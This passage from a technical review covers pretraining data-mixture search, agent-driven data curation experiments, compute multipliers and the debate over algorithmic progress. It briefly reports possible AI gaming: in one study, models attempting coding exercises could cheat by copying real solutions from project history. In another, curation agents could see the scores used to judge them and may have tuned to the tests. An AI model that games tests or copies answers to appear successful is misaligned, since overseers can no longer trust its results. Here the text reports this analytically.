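Here fⱼ(x) is the predicted score for ability j, wⱼ is the importance Poolside gives it, and x₀ is the hand-made mixture. The KL term is a penalty that is zero when x equals x₀ and grows as x moves away from it, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty makes sense because 60 runs are very few for fitting regressions on 50 shares. Even a formula without pair terms would have 50 coefficients, and including every pair would add more than 1,200. Without the penalty, the search would probably drift toward mixtures for which the regressions were wrong.

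Poolside tested the new mixture on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Compared with the hand-made mixture, it raised the score on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, by 43 percent and the GSM8K score by 41 percent. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that the search had not used, rose by 39 percent. But the score on the harder part of ARC fell by 6.8 percent, and the scores on three tests of common sense fell by about 1 percent each.

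These changes are large because Poolside was aiming at particular skills. Its final mixture was 31 percent raw code, 25 percent web pages, 25 percent synthetic and code-related text, 9 percent mathematics, and smaller shares of other data. A developer with other goals would set different weights and get a different mixture from the same 60 proxies.

The search took fairly little compute for a run of this size. One set of proxy models used at most about 2 percent of the compute that Poolside used to pretrain XS.2, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token for training.

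### Where small models mislead

The correlations in these studies are high partly because the task is easy. Random mixtures include some with almost no web text, and any reasonable proxy will rank those low. A developer needs to choose among good mixtures, which is harder. When Li and colleagues looked only at the best quarter of their 96 reference models, the correlation fell to 0.59 for merged models and 0.57 for the set of separately trained proxies that used the most compute.

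Mathematics and code are a particular worry, because a tiny or barely trained model can't solve the problems. RegMix avoids this by measuring loss on web pages, so its correlation of 0.97 isn't evidence about mathematical skill. In Li and colleagues' tests, proxies trained on 2 billion tokens each ranked all the mixtures fairly well for mathematics, with a correlation of 0.85. Within the best quarter of mixtures, the correlation was only −0.20, but it rose to 0.97 with 12 billion tokens per proxy. Each quarter contains only 24 mixtures, so these figures are rough, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

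The same weakness appeared when the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of the chosen mixtures. They ranked the results separately for general ability, code and mathematics, then averaged the ranks, so a lower number is better. CLIMB's mixture, based on 112 short proxy runs, had an average rank of 41.67, the same as a mixture with equal shares. With half as many proxy runs, each four times as long, CLIMB's average rank improved to 30.00. The mixtures found by merging had average ranks between 27.67 and 31.33.

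Proxy size seems to matter less when the goal is general ability. Zhao and colleagues increased their proxies from 1 million to 120 million parameters and saw almost no change in the large model's average score. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, increasing the proxy from 62 million to 350 million parameters added 0.3 points. Both studies mostly tested reading and common sense, where small models already show some ability.

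The ranking of mixtures, like that of filters, can change when text starts to repeat. A proxy trained on 1 billion tokens may never encounter the same Wikipedia article twice, while the large model might encounter it ten times. Held and colleagues imitated this by shrinking every source until a short run repeated it as often as a run of 1.6 trillion tokens would. Nearly equal shares had done well when text was plentiful but did badly with this repetition, and nearly proportional shares did the opposite.

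"Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility" compared nine existing approaches, including three versions of DoReMi, on models with up to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax ranked best both when text was plentiful and when it had to be repeated, although it uses no training runs and no estimate of quality. UtiliMax, the paper's own method, improved on UniMax, so measuring the value of each source can help. But UtiliMax kept the epoch cap and the preference for variety that had made UniMax strong.

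*Aioli* (2024) reports similar trouble with learned shares. In tests on six sets of sources with 160-million-parameter models, each earlier method had higher perplexity than equal shares on at least one set, by up to 6.9 points, despite using extra training runs. The paper's own method, which adjusts the shares during the final run, beat equal shares on all six sets, but by only 0.27 points on average.

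The paper also took shares that various methods had learned on short runs and used them in longer ones. Adjusting those shares during the longer runs improved perplexity in 28 of 30 cases. This fits with RegMix-D's advantage over RegMix and suggests that the best mixture for a short run often isn't the best for a long one.

A developer should therefore compare any learned mixture with UniMax and with a mixture of mostly web text before crediting the search for any gains. The Pile's original shares are a weak baseline, and much of the early evidence for learned mixtures comes from improvements over them. AutoMixer's gains on code are too large for a weak baseline to explain, but Poolside compared it only with its own hand-made mixture.

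### What a better curator could improve

Most of this work does not use a language model's judgment. Training proxies, averaging their parameters and fitting regressions take compute, and a better curator would not improve how a developer does them. More compute does help, because it allows more and longer proxy runs.

The curator first affects the mixture when the developer sorts and cleans the text. In CLIMB, Nemotron-340B's grades determined which clusters the search could use. Diao and colleagues varied the number of clusters, the size of the proxies and the search budget but kept the same grader, so their results don't show whether a better grader would have led to a better mixture. The number of clusters made little difference, which suggests that the search can work even with fairly rough domains.

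Estimating a source's value depends more directly on the curator. However, Held and colleagues' language model already did this about as well as training a proxy on each source, so a stronger one has limited room to improve. It might help more by predicting how sources work together. UtiliMax assumes that each source's value is independent of the others, but Mao and Du found that many domains were useful mainly in combination with web pages.

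The gains from repeating these searches don't compound. DoReMi passes its mixture proportions from one round to the next and converges within three rounds. CLIMB's rounds improve a regression, but the better model trained on the resulting mixture isn't used in the next search. Developers also have to search again when the data, goals or length of training change, because the old proportions may no longer suit them.

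A stronger model could still speed up the search by doing the engineers' work in it. At Poolside, agents already design and run experiments on individual changes, monitor the training runs and analyze the results.

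## Letting agents search for data recipes

In the methods described so far, people designed the search, and a language model did at most one fixed job within it. In 2026, several teams gave more of the design work to agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. The agent writes a program to select or clean the data, trains a proxy model on the output, checks the score and tries again. A small model is enough for most rewriting, but deciding what to try next is more like research, so a more capable model might do it better.

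### AutoData's search

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents choose about 14.4 million of the 553 million documents in ClimbMix (2.6 percent), the 400-billion-token dataset that came out of CLIMB's mixture search.

An agent can't read that many documents, so its program works from a table of measurements called the feature bank. For each document, the table gives:

- its length, and how much its short word sequences repeat
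- one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as a news article or an FAQ
- how well a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters predicts it
- for a subset only, Gemini 3 Flash's counts of false claims, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps.

The team scored each program by training four proxies on 880,000 of the documents the program selected. Each proxy had 125 million parameters and a different random seed. Scoring took about ten minutes on four GPUs. The agent then received the score with a summary of its earlier attempts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each made 200 attempts to lower the loss on held-out ClimbMix text and another 200 to raise CORE, DCLM's 22-test average expressed as a fraction. Each search of 200 attempts took about 130 GPU-hours.

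### One recipe, line by line

The recipe with the lowest proxy loss runs as follows:

1. Fill a third of the places with documents drawn at random, whatever their quality.
2. For each remaining place, draw three candidates at random.
3. Score every candidate with s = d + p × (d + 1)/2 − l − r.
4. Subtract part of the average score of candidates with the same topic and format. The part is larger for common combinations, so they don't crowd out the rest.
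5. Add a random number to each score and keep the highest of the three.

In the formula, d is high for varied wording and p is high for text that the Qwen model predicts well. Both lie between −1 and 1. The penalties l and r lie between 0 and 1. They grow as a document moves away from typical values, l for its length and r for its number of characters per token.

The multiplier (d + 1)/2 reduces the reward that boilerplate would get in a plain sum for being easy to predict. Suppose a page of license terms has d = −0.8, p = 0.9 and penalties of 0.4 in total. A plain sum gives −0.3, but the recipe gives −0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −1.11. A page of baking advice with d = 0.4, p = 0.5 and penalties of 0.3 gets 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.45.

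The random numbers in step 5 follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes each candidate's chance of winning proportional to e^s. If the third candidate scores 0 and step 4 changes nothing, the baking page wins 54 percent of the time, the third page 35 percent and the license terms 11 percent. This filter is very gentle, since it fills a third of the places at random and, in this example, picks a clearly bad page for about one in nine of the rest. The best recipe from the CORE searches is gentler still in one respect, since it fills half the places at random.

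### Little left to gain on a curated corpus

Meng and colleagues then trained larger models on the selected text, without any new search, and compared them with models trained on documents chosen at random or by older methods. The table gives the loss in bits per byte and the CORE score:

| How the documents were chosen | Loss, 125 million parameters | Loss, 1.3 billion | CORE, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
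| At random | 0.9484 | 0.7055 | 0.261 |
| AutoData, searched on loss | 0.9475 | 0.7065 | 0.265 |
| AutoData, searched on CORE | 0.9529 | 0.7064 | 0.273 |
| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.7124 | 0.257 |
| Middle range of perplexity | 0.9605 | 0.7267 | 0.254 |
| DCLM's classifier | 0.9954 | 0.7499 | 0.247 |

At 125 million parameters, the best recipe lowered the loss by 0.0009. Moving to the next model size, which took six or seven times as much training compute, lowered it by 0.1007, so the recipe helped about as much as 2 percent more compute would. At least one of the two AutoData recipes had a significantly lower loss than random choice at sizes up to 897 million parameters, but the advantage was gone at 1.3 billion. The gains on CORE were not statistically significant at any size.

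Even the small gain at 125 million parameters is doubtful. The significance test covered variation between training seeds but not between samples of documents, which also affects the loss. In a side experiment on the subset with Gemini's annotations, the loss of models trained on randomly selected documents varied by about 0.0008, and GPT-5.5's best recipes beat the random average by about twice that. The best of a few dozen random samples would probably do as well. Gemini's annotations gave the best result in that experiment, but the margin was smaller than the noise.

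The failure of the older methods is more informative. DCLM's classifier had greatly improved student models when it selected from loosely filtered web pages. On ClimbMix it did much worse than random selection, even though Meng and colleagues had retrained it with ClimbMix documents as its ordinary examples. The loss comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier because the test text also came from ClimbMix. Random selection matches that text by construction, and any strong filter makes the selection less like it. But the classifier also did worse than random selection on CORE at 1.3 billion parameters, and this objection applies much less to CORE.

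The most likely explanation is that ClimbMix left little room for improvement. Its obviously bad pages were already gone, so simple measurements such as length and predictability mostly separate one kind of decent text from another, and strict selection reduces variety without removing much junk. In NanoChat, the small open training project that AutoData builds on, switching the training text from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix had already cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 27 percent. The agents started from ClimbMix and had perhaps 2 percent left to gain.

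Better selection from ClimbMix may still be possible. The agents had only shallow information about each document, and a larger search might find a selection method that still helps at scale. But the result is discouraging for developers hoping for repeated gains from selection.

### Agents that mostly adjust one idea

GPT-5.5 wrote 91 percent of its loss recipes as tournaments like the one above. Opus and Gemini never did, and usually divided the documents into groups and gave each group a quota. All three models used length, repetition and predictability in nearly every recipe.

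Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, studied such habits more closely with a benchmark called Curation-Bench. It mainly tests vision-language instruction tuning, a later training stage in which a model learns to answer questions about images, so its results are only indirect evidence about pretraining. In each of ten rounds, the agent chooses 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000, and fixed software trains a 7-billion-parameter model on them and returns its scores on eight tests.

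Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 33.7 with Opus 4.7, compared with 31.9 for random choice and 33.3 for ICONS, a published selection method. The agent's result is the best of ten attempts, so a fairer comparison is with the best of ten random selections, which scored 32.5. Another published method, LESS, scored 33.6 when the team adapted it to the task, so the agent roughly matched good human methods without anyone telling it how.

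It got there with little imagination. In one session, Claude Code began by balancing the sources of the images and leaving out text-only examples, which scored 33.06. It spent most of the remaining rounds moving a few hundred examples from one source to another and finished at 33.74. Kang and colleagues tried several ways to broaden the search:

| Instructions to Claude Code | Average score | Best session | Rounds trying a new kind of method |
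|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| A list of possible strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional summaries of papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Must give evidence for each change | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Must adapt a published method each round | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

Offering the agent ideas changed its notes more than its programs. Requiring it to use a published method worked better, at least in the best session. In that session, the agent chose examples on which the model had a high loss, then dropped those with the very highest loss because they were probably noise. The result beat the score ICONS got with ten times as many examples. But scores under this rule varied by 0.8 points between sessions, so the higher average may be luck. When the agent had to give evidence for each change, its reasoning looked more careful, but its results were worse.

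Longer searches helped too. When the team allowed up to 50 rounds, average scores were still rising at the end.

Curation-Bench includes one small pretraining test, in which the agent filters image-caption pairs from the web to train a model that matches images to captions. Using all the pairs gave an average score of 0.134 over 38 tasks, the best existing filter gave 0.147, and Claude Code reached 0.166. That is a far larger improvement than AutoData found, and it came from a pool that still contained plenty of bad data.

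In all these experiments, the agent could see the scores on which the team later judged it, so it may have tuned its choices to the test questions. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, kept separate tests hidden from the agents, though they studied fine-tuning, a later training stage. For mathematics, a model fine-tuned on the agents' selection averaged 65.6 percent on the hidden tests, compared with 59.7 percent for a random selection. However, later improvements in the visible score did not always carry over to the hidden tests, so a search whose visible score is still rising at round 50 may have stopped producing better models earlier.

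### Searching for cleaning instructions and synthetic text

Agents can also edit documents instead of choosing among them. *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes DataEvolve, a system that searches for the best cleaning instructions for each kind of page. One model looks for problems in sample pages, a second writes instructions, a third applies them to 500 pages, and a fourth grades 50 of the results from 1 to 10 and explains what went wrong. After 30 rounds, the system keeps the instructions with the highest grade. It doesn't train proxy models, so each round takes little compute, but the outcome depends entirely on the fourth model's judgment.

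The team ran this on eight groups of academic web pages from Nemotron-CC, totaling 672 billion tokens. The best instructions mostly removed web clutter and repaired formatting while preserving details such as equations and drug names. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged 40.17 over 18 tests with the original pages, 41.20 with pages cleaned under lower-graded instructions, and 44.13 with pages cleaned under the best instructions.

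Almost nine-tenths of this gain came from four multiple-choice tests on which the student trained on the original pages scored close to chance. The MMLU score, for instance, rose from 27.5 to 46.1, while the HellaSwag score fell by 3 points. Small models often stay near chance on such tests until they learn to answer in the required form, so the jump probably exaggerates the difference in knowledge. The gain may still be large for a corpus that NVIDIA had already filtered. The new dataset also beat DCLM's by 1.7 points overall, but it was 2.4 points behind on the 14 tests outside those four.

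Mi and colleagues conclude that repeated refinement is essential, but they didn't train a student with the instructions from the first round. Their comparison therefore shows only that highly graded instructions beat lower-graded ones.

*PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) compares the result of an agent's search with the agent's first draft. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a program that generates abstract strings, such as nested brackets, and a student model trains on these before any real text. The agent rewrote the program over ten rounds, using feedback, and the team then trained new students on each version for the same number of steps. Across four sets of text and code, the final program gave a perplexity 0.155 lower than the first draft and 0.140 lower than a search that made random edits, so the feedback helped the agent improve the program.

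Most of the improvement came early. The program from the middle of the search had already gained 0.126, and the last four rewrites added only 0.029. The lead over the other programs was 0.78 to 1.55 after 2,000 steps on real text, but only 0.06 to 0.14 after 20,000. The experiment is clean, but its students had only 690,000 parameters, far fewer than models used in practice.

### Agents in a full training run

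*No Second Run* (2026), by SII and Xinxu AI, describes agents working on a full-sized model with 30 billion parameters and 11.8 trillion training tokens. The team could not score data recipes by repeating a run that takes months. It also distrusted proxies, because a question involving data, architecture and training settings together can need a proxy study as large as the run itself. Mi and colleagues had a related concern because the ranking of cleaning strategies could reverse during training in their experiments.

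The team therefore gave the agents smaller jobs, each with its own measure of success. To build a quality classifier, agents studied its errors on a labeled test set and revised the labeling prompt. To collect a website's pages, they rewrote the crawler until it had found most of the estimated total. They also traced strange behavior in early versions of the model to the training data. One version answered a request for a dinner recommendation with a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. Agents searched 1,053 subsets of the data for similar text and found the source, a badly filtered set of synthetic questions. People decided which problems to pursue and approved the repairs.

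After 1 trillion tokens, the average score over 22 benchmarks was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The team changed the training settings and the data together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the agents' work on data.

To produce more training text, the agents turned 220,000 proposed changes to software projects into exercises with automatic tests, and open-weight models attempted them. About 1.1 million records of these attempts passed the checks, giving more than 100 billion tokens for the last part of pretraining. The agents had to look for cheating, such as copying the real solution from a project's history. A stronger model should be able to supply records of harder work, because it can solve harder tasks without cheating. This links better models to better data more directly than rephrasing does, though *No Second Run*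 doesn't measure how much these records helped.

### Whether a better agent finds better recipes

There is little evidence on how much the choice of model matters. In Curation-Bench, the average scores were 33.7 for Claude Code, 33.3 for OpenAI's Codex, 33.2 for an agent using Qwen3.5 and 32.8 for one using Kimi K2.5. The order is plausible, but the agents ran in different software and the gaps are about as large as the variation between sessions. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, report the same data-cleaning experiment as DataEvolve, so their figures are not independent confirmation. They also ran their search system with GPT-5-mini and with the open model Qwen3-32B on a geometry puzzle about packing circles into a square. Both ended at similar scores, but feedback on that puzzle is quick and exact.

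Pretraining data gives slower and noisier feedback, which could make good judgment more valuable or leave even a very good researcher with too little to learn from. AutoData doesn't show which is true, because it compared three frontier models and no weaker one. For now, agents are also limited as researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) report that recent models asked to invent a training method achieved at most 15 percent of the gain from a recent human-invented method they had not seen.

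## Measuring how much the data work gained

Most studies report gains in benchmark points, but a one-point gain can take a little extra training on one test and a great deal on another. To compare gains, researchers convert them into a compute multiplier, the factor by which a change cuts the training compute needed to reach a given score. A multiplier of 2 means the student model reaches that score with half the compute. AutoData's best recipe helped a small student about as much as 2 percent more compute would have.

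### From a benchmark gain to a compute multiplier

The most direct method is to fix the score and measure how much training it takes. The leaderboard for Andrej Karpathy's nanochat works this way. Contributors try to beat GPT-2's CORE score of 0.256525 in the shortest time on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. In February 2026 the record was 2.76 hours, with FineWeb-Edu as the training text. In March Karpathy switched to ClimbMix, and the record fell to 2.02 hours, a saving of 27 percent. The multiplier is

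old time / new time = 2.76 / 2.02 = 1 / (1 − 0.27) = 1.37

A 27 percent saving is therefore worth as much as 37 percent more compute.

Compute fell by nearly the same proportion as training time, which is only a proxy for it. Karpathy's settings, recorded in nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes, imply that the old run trained about 918 million parameters on 7.6 billion tokens and the new one about 730 million on 6.9 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, the old run used 4.2 × 10^19 operations and the new one 3.0 × 10^19. Most of the saving came from the smaller model, and the rest from less text.

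Most experiments fix the compute and compare the scores, and then the conversion also needs the baseline's scores at several budgets. Suppose a student trained on ordinary text scores 40 with 10^18 operations and 44 with 10^19, so it gains 4 points for each tenfold increase. With new text, a student scores 42 at 10^18. Then

multiplier = 10^(points gained / points per tenfold increase) = 10^(2/4) = 3.2

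If the baseline gained only 2 points per tenfold increase, the same 2-point improvement would count as a multiplier of 10. Large multipliers often come from flat curves like this, as SynPro's ratios do.

The multiplier also depends on the test. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's models with open ones by their loss on unseen text. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with 48 times less compute when tested on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. It matched NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with 47 times less compute on private code, but only 15 times less on mathematical reasoning. These figures cover Magic's whole recipe, so they don't show how much of the gain came from data.

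### Seven years of recipes and corpora

To separate the effect of data from that of other factors, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, picked one published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest pair was the recipe for the open model OLMo 2 and the Ultra-FineWeb corpus.

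They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 operations. To measure multipliers, they also trained students at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19, trying several model sizes at each budget to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Each point on the resulting curves averages at least three seeds. Every run used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. They scored models on OLMES, an average over ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, rather than by loss on a single text, which would have favored whichever corpus most resembled that text.

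| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The first two totals are for the 10^19 budget. The 12.0 means that a student trained on 2025 text needed about 8 × 10^17 operations to match the best student trained on 2019 text.

The last row deserves more attention than the headline. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to a factor of 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or only 15 times over six years. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the share of the gain credited to the data depends on whether the data or the recipe improved first. If the data came first, the better recipe added only a factor of 1.25, whereas if the recipe came first, the better data added a factor of about 4, slightly more than the recipe's 3.7.

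Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because a simple sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across the grid. But even if the effects on scores add, the compute multipliers can't be assumed to multiply, since gaining a point takes a different amount of compute at different places on the curve. The grid also had only one seed per combination.

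The experiments were tiny, and the largest compute budget was about a third of one two-hour nanochat run. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which can tolerate more junk, as Mohri and colleagues found. They also think many advances in model design mattered mainly because they made large runs possible, by preventing crashes or saving memory. An experiment at 10^19 operations can't measure that benefit, so data probably accounts for a smaller share of the gains at the frontier than in the grid.

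The results might have been different with other tests. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, a note on experiments with two data mixes, found that the OLMES tests were much less sensitive to the change of mix than DCLM's core tests. In Patel and Han's experiment, training on the Pile even led to lower scores than training on OpenWebText, probably because OLMES does little to test knowledge of patents, legal opinions or code.

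### What model judgments contributed

The grid swaps whole corpora, so it doesn't show how much of the factor of 12 came from larger crawls, better text extraction or better filters. But the larger crawls can only have helped indirectly, by giving the filters more pages to choose from, because even the oldest corpus, OpenWebText, was large enough to avoid repetition. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 operations is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion.

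The effect of filtering is easier to isolate in Penedo and colleagues' experiments, because FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu come from the same crawls and the same extraction program. A student trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu matched the MMLU score of one trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb, a multiplier of about 9 from model-judged filtering alone. The filtered text gave a higher loss on ordinary web pages, so the multiplier there was below 1.

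OLMES includes school and exam questions, so filtering could account for a large part of the 12. It is still unclear how much of that to credit to language models. OpenWebText was also filtered, using human votes. A language model graded some of the pages behind Ultra-FineWeb's classifier, but the MiniCPM team chose the classifier's examples by training on them and measuring the result.

Patel and Han did not include rewriting or any other synthetic data in their comparison, so their figure of 12 doesn't show whether generated text can replace fresh text once the good pages run out.

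### The dispute over algorithmic progress

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder that they call algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, collects estimates of this remainder, most of which fall between 3x and 20x a year. Including later training stages, he guesses about 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 50x. He finds that rate hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, because it implies a millionfold gain between them.

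Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues that most of the remainder comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they pay specialist companies huge sums for more. His clearest example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 with almost the same architecture. He proposed testing the idea by training models on each combination of old and new recipes and datasets, much as Patel and Han later did, and he expected the datasets to matter more.

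Ho considers this the best case for data, but he doubts that it explains everything. Some of the studies he collected tried to leave out models trained on synthetic data or on a larger model's output, and still found very fast progress. He also notes that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of BERT, an early language model, with 3 percent of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. Synthetic data likewise looks more efficient than it is when a study doesn't count the generator's compute.

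His other explanation is that some methods help more as training compute grows. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, a modern Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. A developer who switches once and then keeps adding compute therefore appears to make algorithmic progress every year. Ho notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. He takes both explanations seriously, but thinks data better explains the past year, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

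In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) extends the argument about scale, estimating that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself and well-chosen settings, have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Byrnes thinks that estimate mostly reflects the one-time switch to Transformers, which shows up repeatedly as models grow. Better data can't justify the estimate, because it is based on perplexity, which improves only slightly when developers choose text to suit a benchmark.

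The cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 600, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 with an early version of nanochat. Byrnes suggested, as an admitted guess, that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, engineering tuned to the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. His figures for algorithms and data are not far from the 3.7 and 12 that Patel and Han measured months later.

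Readers objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of changes and left out dozens of newer ones, and that small experiments could easily miss methods whose benefits appear at scale. One of them cited DeepMind's Gopher as a hidden algorithmic gain, since it matched the HellaSwag scores of two later model families with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on a collection with about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody in the exchange could tell which explanation was right, because DeepMind had changed the data and the training method together. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as algorithmic progress. One reader wanted to include synthetic data, because better algorithms produce it, and the same argument could apply to a filter trained on a language model's grades.

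Newer evidence from the largest models has the same problem. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all measured on the same unseen text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. gw (2026) replied in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so the jump may combine delayed growth in compute with two years of accumulated research. More code in the training mixture would also lower a loss measured on code, and the published trend isn't enough to separate these causes.

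### A finite crawl and faster research

Most of the corpora in Patel and Han's grid are different selections from the same Common Crawl. They describe improving the filters as using up a finite stock, since each better filter gets closer to the best selection the crawl allows, and the web isn't growing fast enough to raise that limit much. If synthetic data adds little, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, but they stress that they have no evidence that it will.

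Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comment Patel and Han report, points out that much of the past progress came from work automated researchers could do: change the data, train a small model, check the score and try again. Data progress might therefore speed up greatly once AI takes over AI research.

nanochat provides a small example, though not with data. Less than a week after the switch to ClimbMix, Karpathy merged a set of changes that an agent had found by experimenting on a 12-layer model. They carried over to the 24-layer one and cut the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a multiplier of 1.12. AutoData's agents, working on the data in much the same way, found perhaps 2 percent.

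That difference suggests a weakness in Greenblatt's reply. Faster experiments would find the best selection from a crawl sooner, but the crawl would still limit how good that selection could be. For lasting gains, the automated researchers would have to find new sources or write text that teaches something the crawl doesn't. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the wider problem of AI systems speeding up their own development, and concludes that data shortages would slow the process without stopping it.

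The split between data and algorithms also matters for that forecast. If methods help only in larger training runs, progress depends on the supply of compute. Ho thinks this makes a runaway loop less likely, though the effect may be weaker where the gains come from data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the measurements much.

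### Checking a claimed gain

Before accepting a multiplier for a new dataset or method, a reader should make these checks:

- Both students had the same size and trained on the same number of tokens, or the comparison counts compute properly.
- The baseline is strong, unlike unfiltered Common Crawl.
- Each side has several seeds, and the gain is larger than the spread between them.
- The count includes the compute spent on grading, searching and rewriting.
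- Someone searched the new text for test questions, including paraphrased ones.
- Some of the tests look nothing like the new text, so the gain isn't just benchmark-format alignment.
- The gain holds at more than one scale, preferably including runs long enough to repeat the text.

The ClimbMix result is a good test case for them because Karpathy published so much detail. The two record runs differed in model size as well as data, though the operation counts account for that. The baseline dataset, FineWeb-Edu, was a strong one. Karpathy had already tried replacing it with FineWeb, DCLM and OLMo's data, and each gave worse results.

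Variation between seeds is a bigger problem. Karpathy ran the ClimbMix version seven times, and the CORE scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with randomly chosen ClimbMix text, going from 20 layers to 24 raised CORE by about 0.025 and took about 2.8 times as much compute. At that rate, ordinary variation between seeds has the same effect on CORE as changing compute by about 25 percent, which is most of the claimed gain.

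The true multiplier could well be higher or lower than 1.37. The FineWeb-Edu record comes from a single run, which scored 0.2602, while the ClimbMix runs averaged 0.2571. If the FineWeb-Edu run had stopped at 0.2571, it would have needed about 12 percent less compute, and the multiplier would drop to about 1.2. But a run counts as a record only if it passes the threshold, which favors lucky runs, so the FineWeb-Edu settings may average less than 0.2602. Karpathy also found that ClimbMix did slightly better when he shuffled its files into a different order.

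The 2.02 hours don't include the work of making ClimbMix. Diao and colleagues had a model with 340 billion parameters grade 1 million texts. If the texts averaged 500 tokens, reading them took about 3.4 × 10^20 operations, more than ten times as many as the nanochat run. The switch saves about 1.1 × 10^19 operations per run, so it would take about 30 runs to save as much compute as the grading used, not counting the search for the mixture. This hardly matters for a dataset that anyone can download and reuse, but a company that built a dataset this way for one small model would use more compute than it saved.

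Karpathy's notes don't mention a check for leaked test questions. CORE's tests are varied, which helps, but CLIMB used practice questions from three benchmarks to guide its search, so the mixture may suit tests of that kind. The loss can't provide a second check, because nanochat measures it on text from the training dataset, which changed with the switch. Measuring both models' loss on a third set of text would have easily avoided this problem.

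The leaderboard tests only one scale. Diao and colleagues' own comparison, with 1 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, used about 80 times as much compute, and ClimbMix still outperformed FineWeb-Edu and the other open datasets. ClimbMix is probably the better dataset for models of this size, but neither experiment trained long enough to repeat it. A training run as long as Llama 3's would have to go through it more than 37 times.

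## Repeating the process over several model generations

A better dataset saves a developer compute once. If the developer then uses the model trained on it to prepare an even better dataset for the next model, the saving could grow with each generation, as in the flywheel that Su and colleagues describe.

### The arithmetic of compounding

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what compounding requires. Compute multipliers from successive rounds multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. Let the first round add d to the logarithm of effective compute, which is the compute a developer would have needed to do as well with the old data. Suppose each later round adds a fraction r of what the previous round added. After many rounds, the total approaches

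d + rd + r²d + r³d + … = d/(1 − r)

if r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table shows the combined multiplier when the first round is worth a factor of 2:

| r | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 3.83 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.73 | 17.1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | None |

With an r of 0.1, the whole series gains barely more than its first round. When r is close to 1, a small increase in it raises the limit a great deal, from 32 at an r of 0.8 to 1,024 at 0.9.

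In practice, r is unlikely to stay constant. It would probably fall as curators used up the good pages in a crawl, and it might rise when models became able to do new work, such as writing correct solutions to hard problems.

### How large r might be

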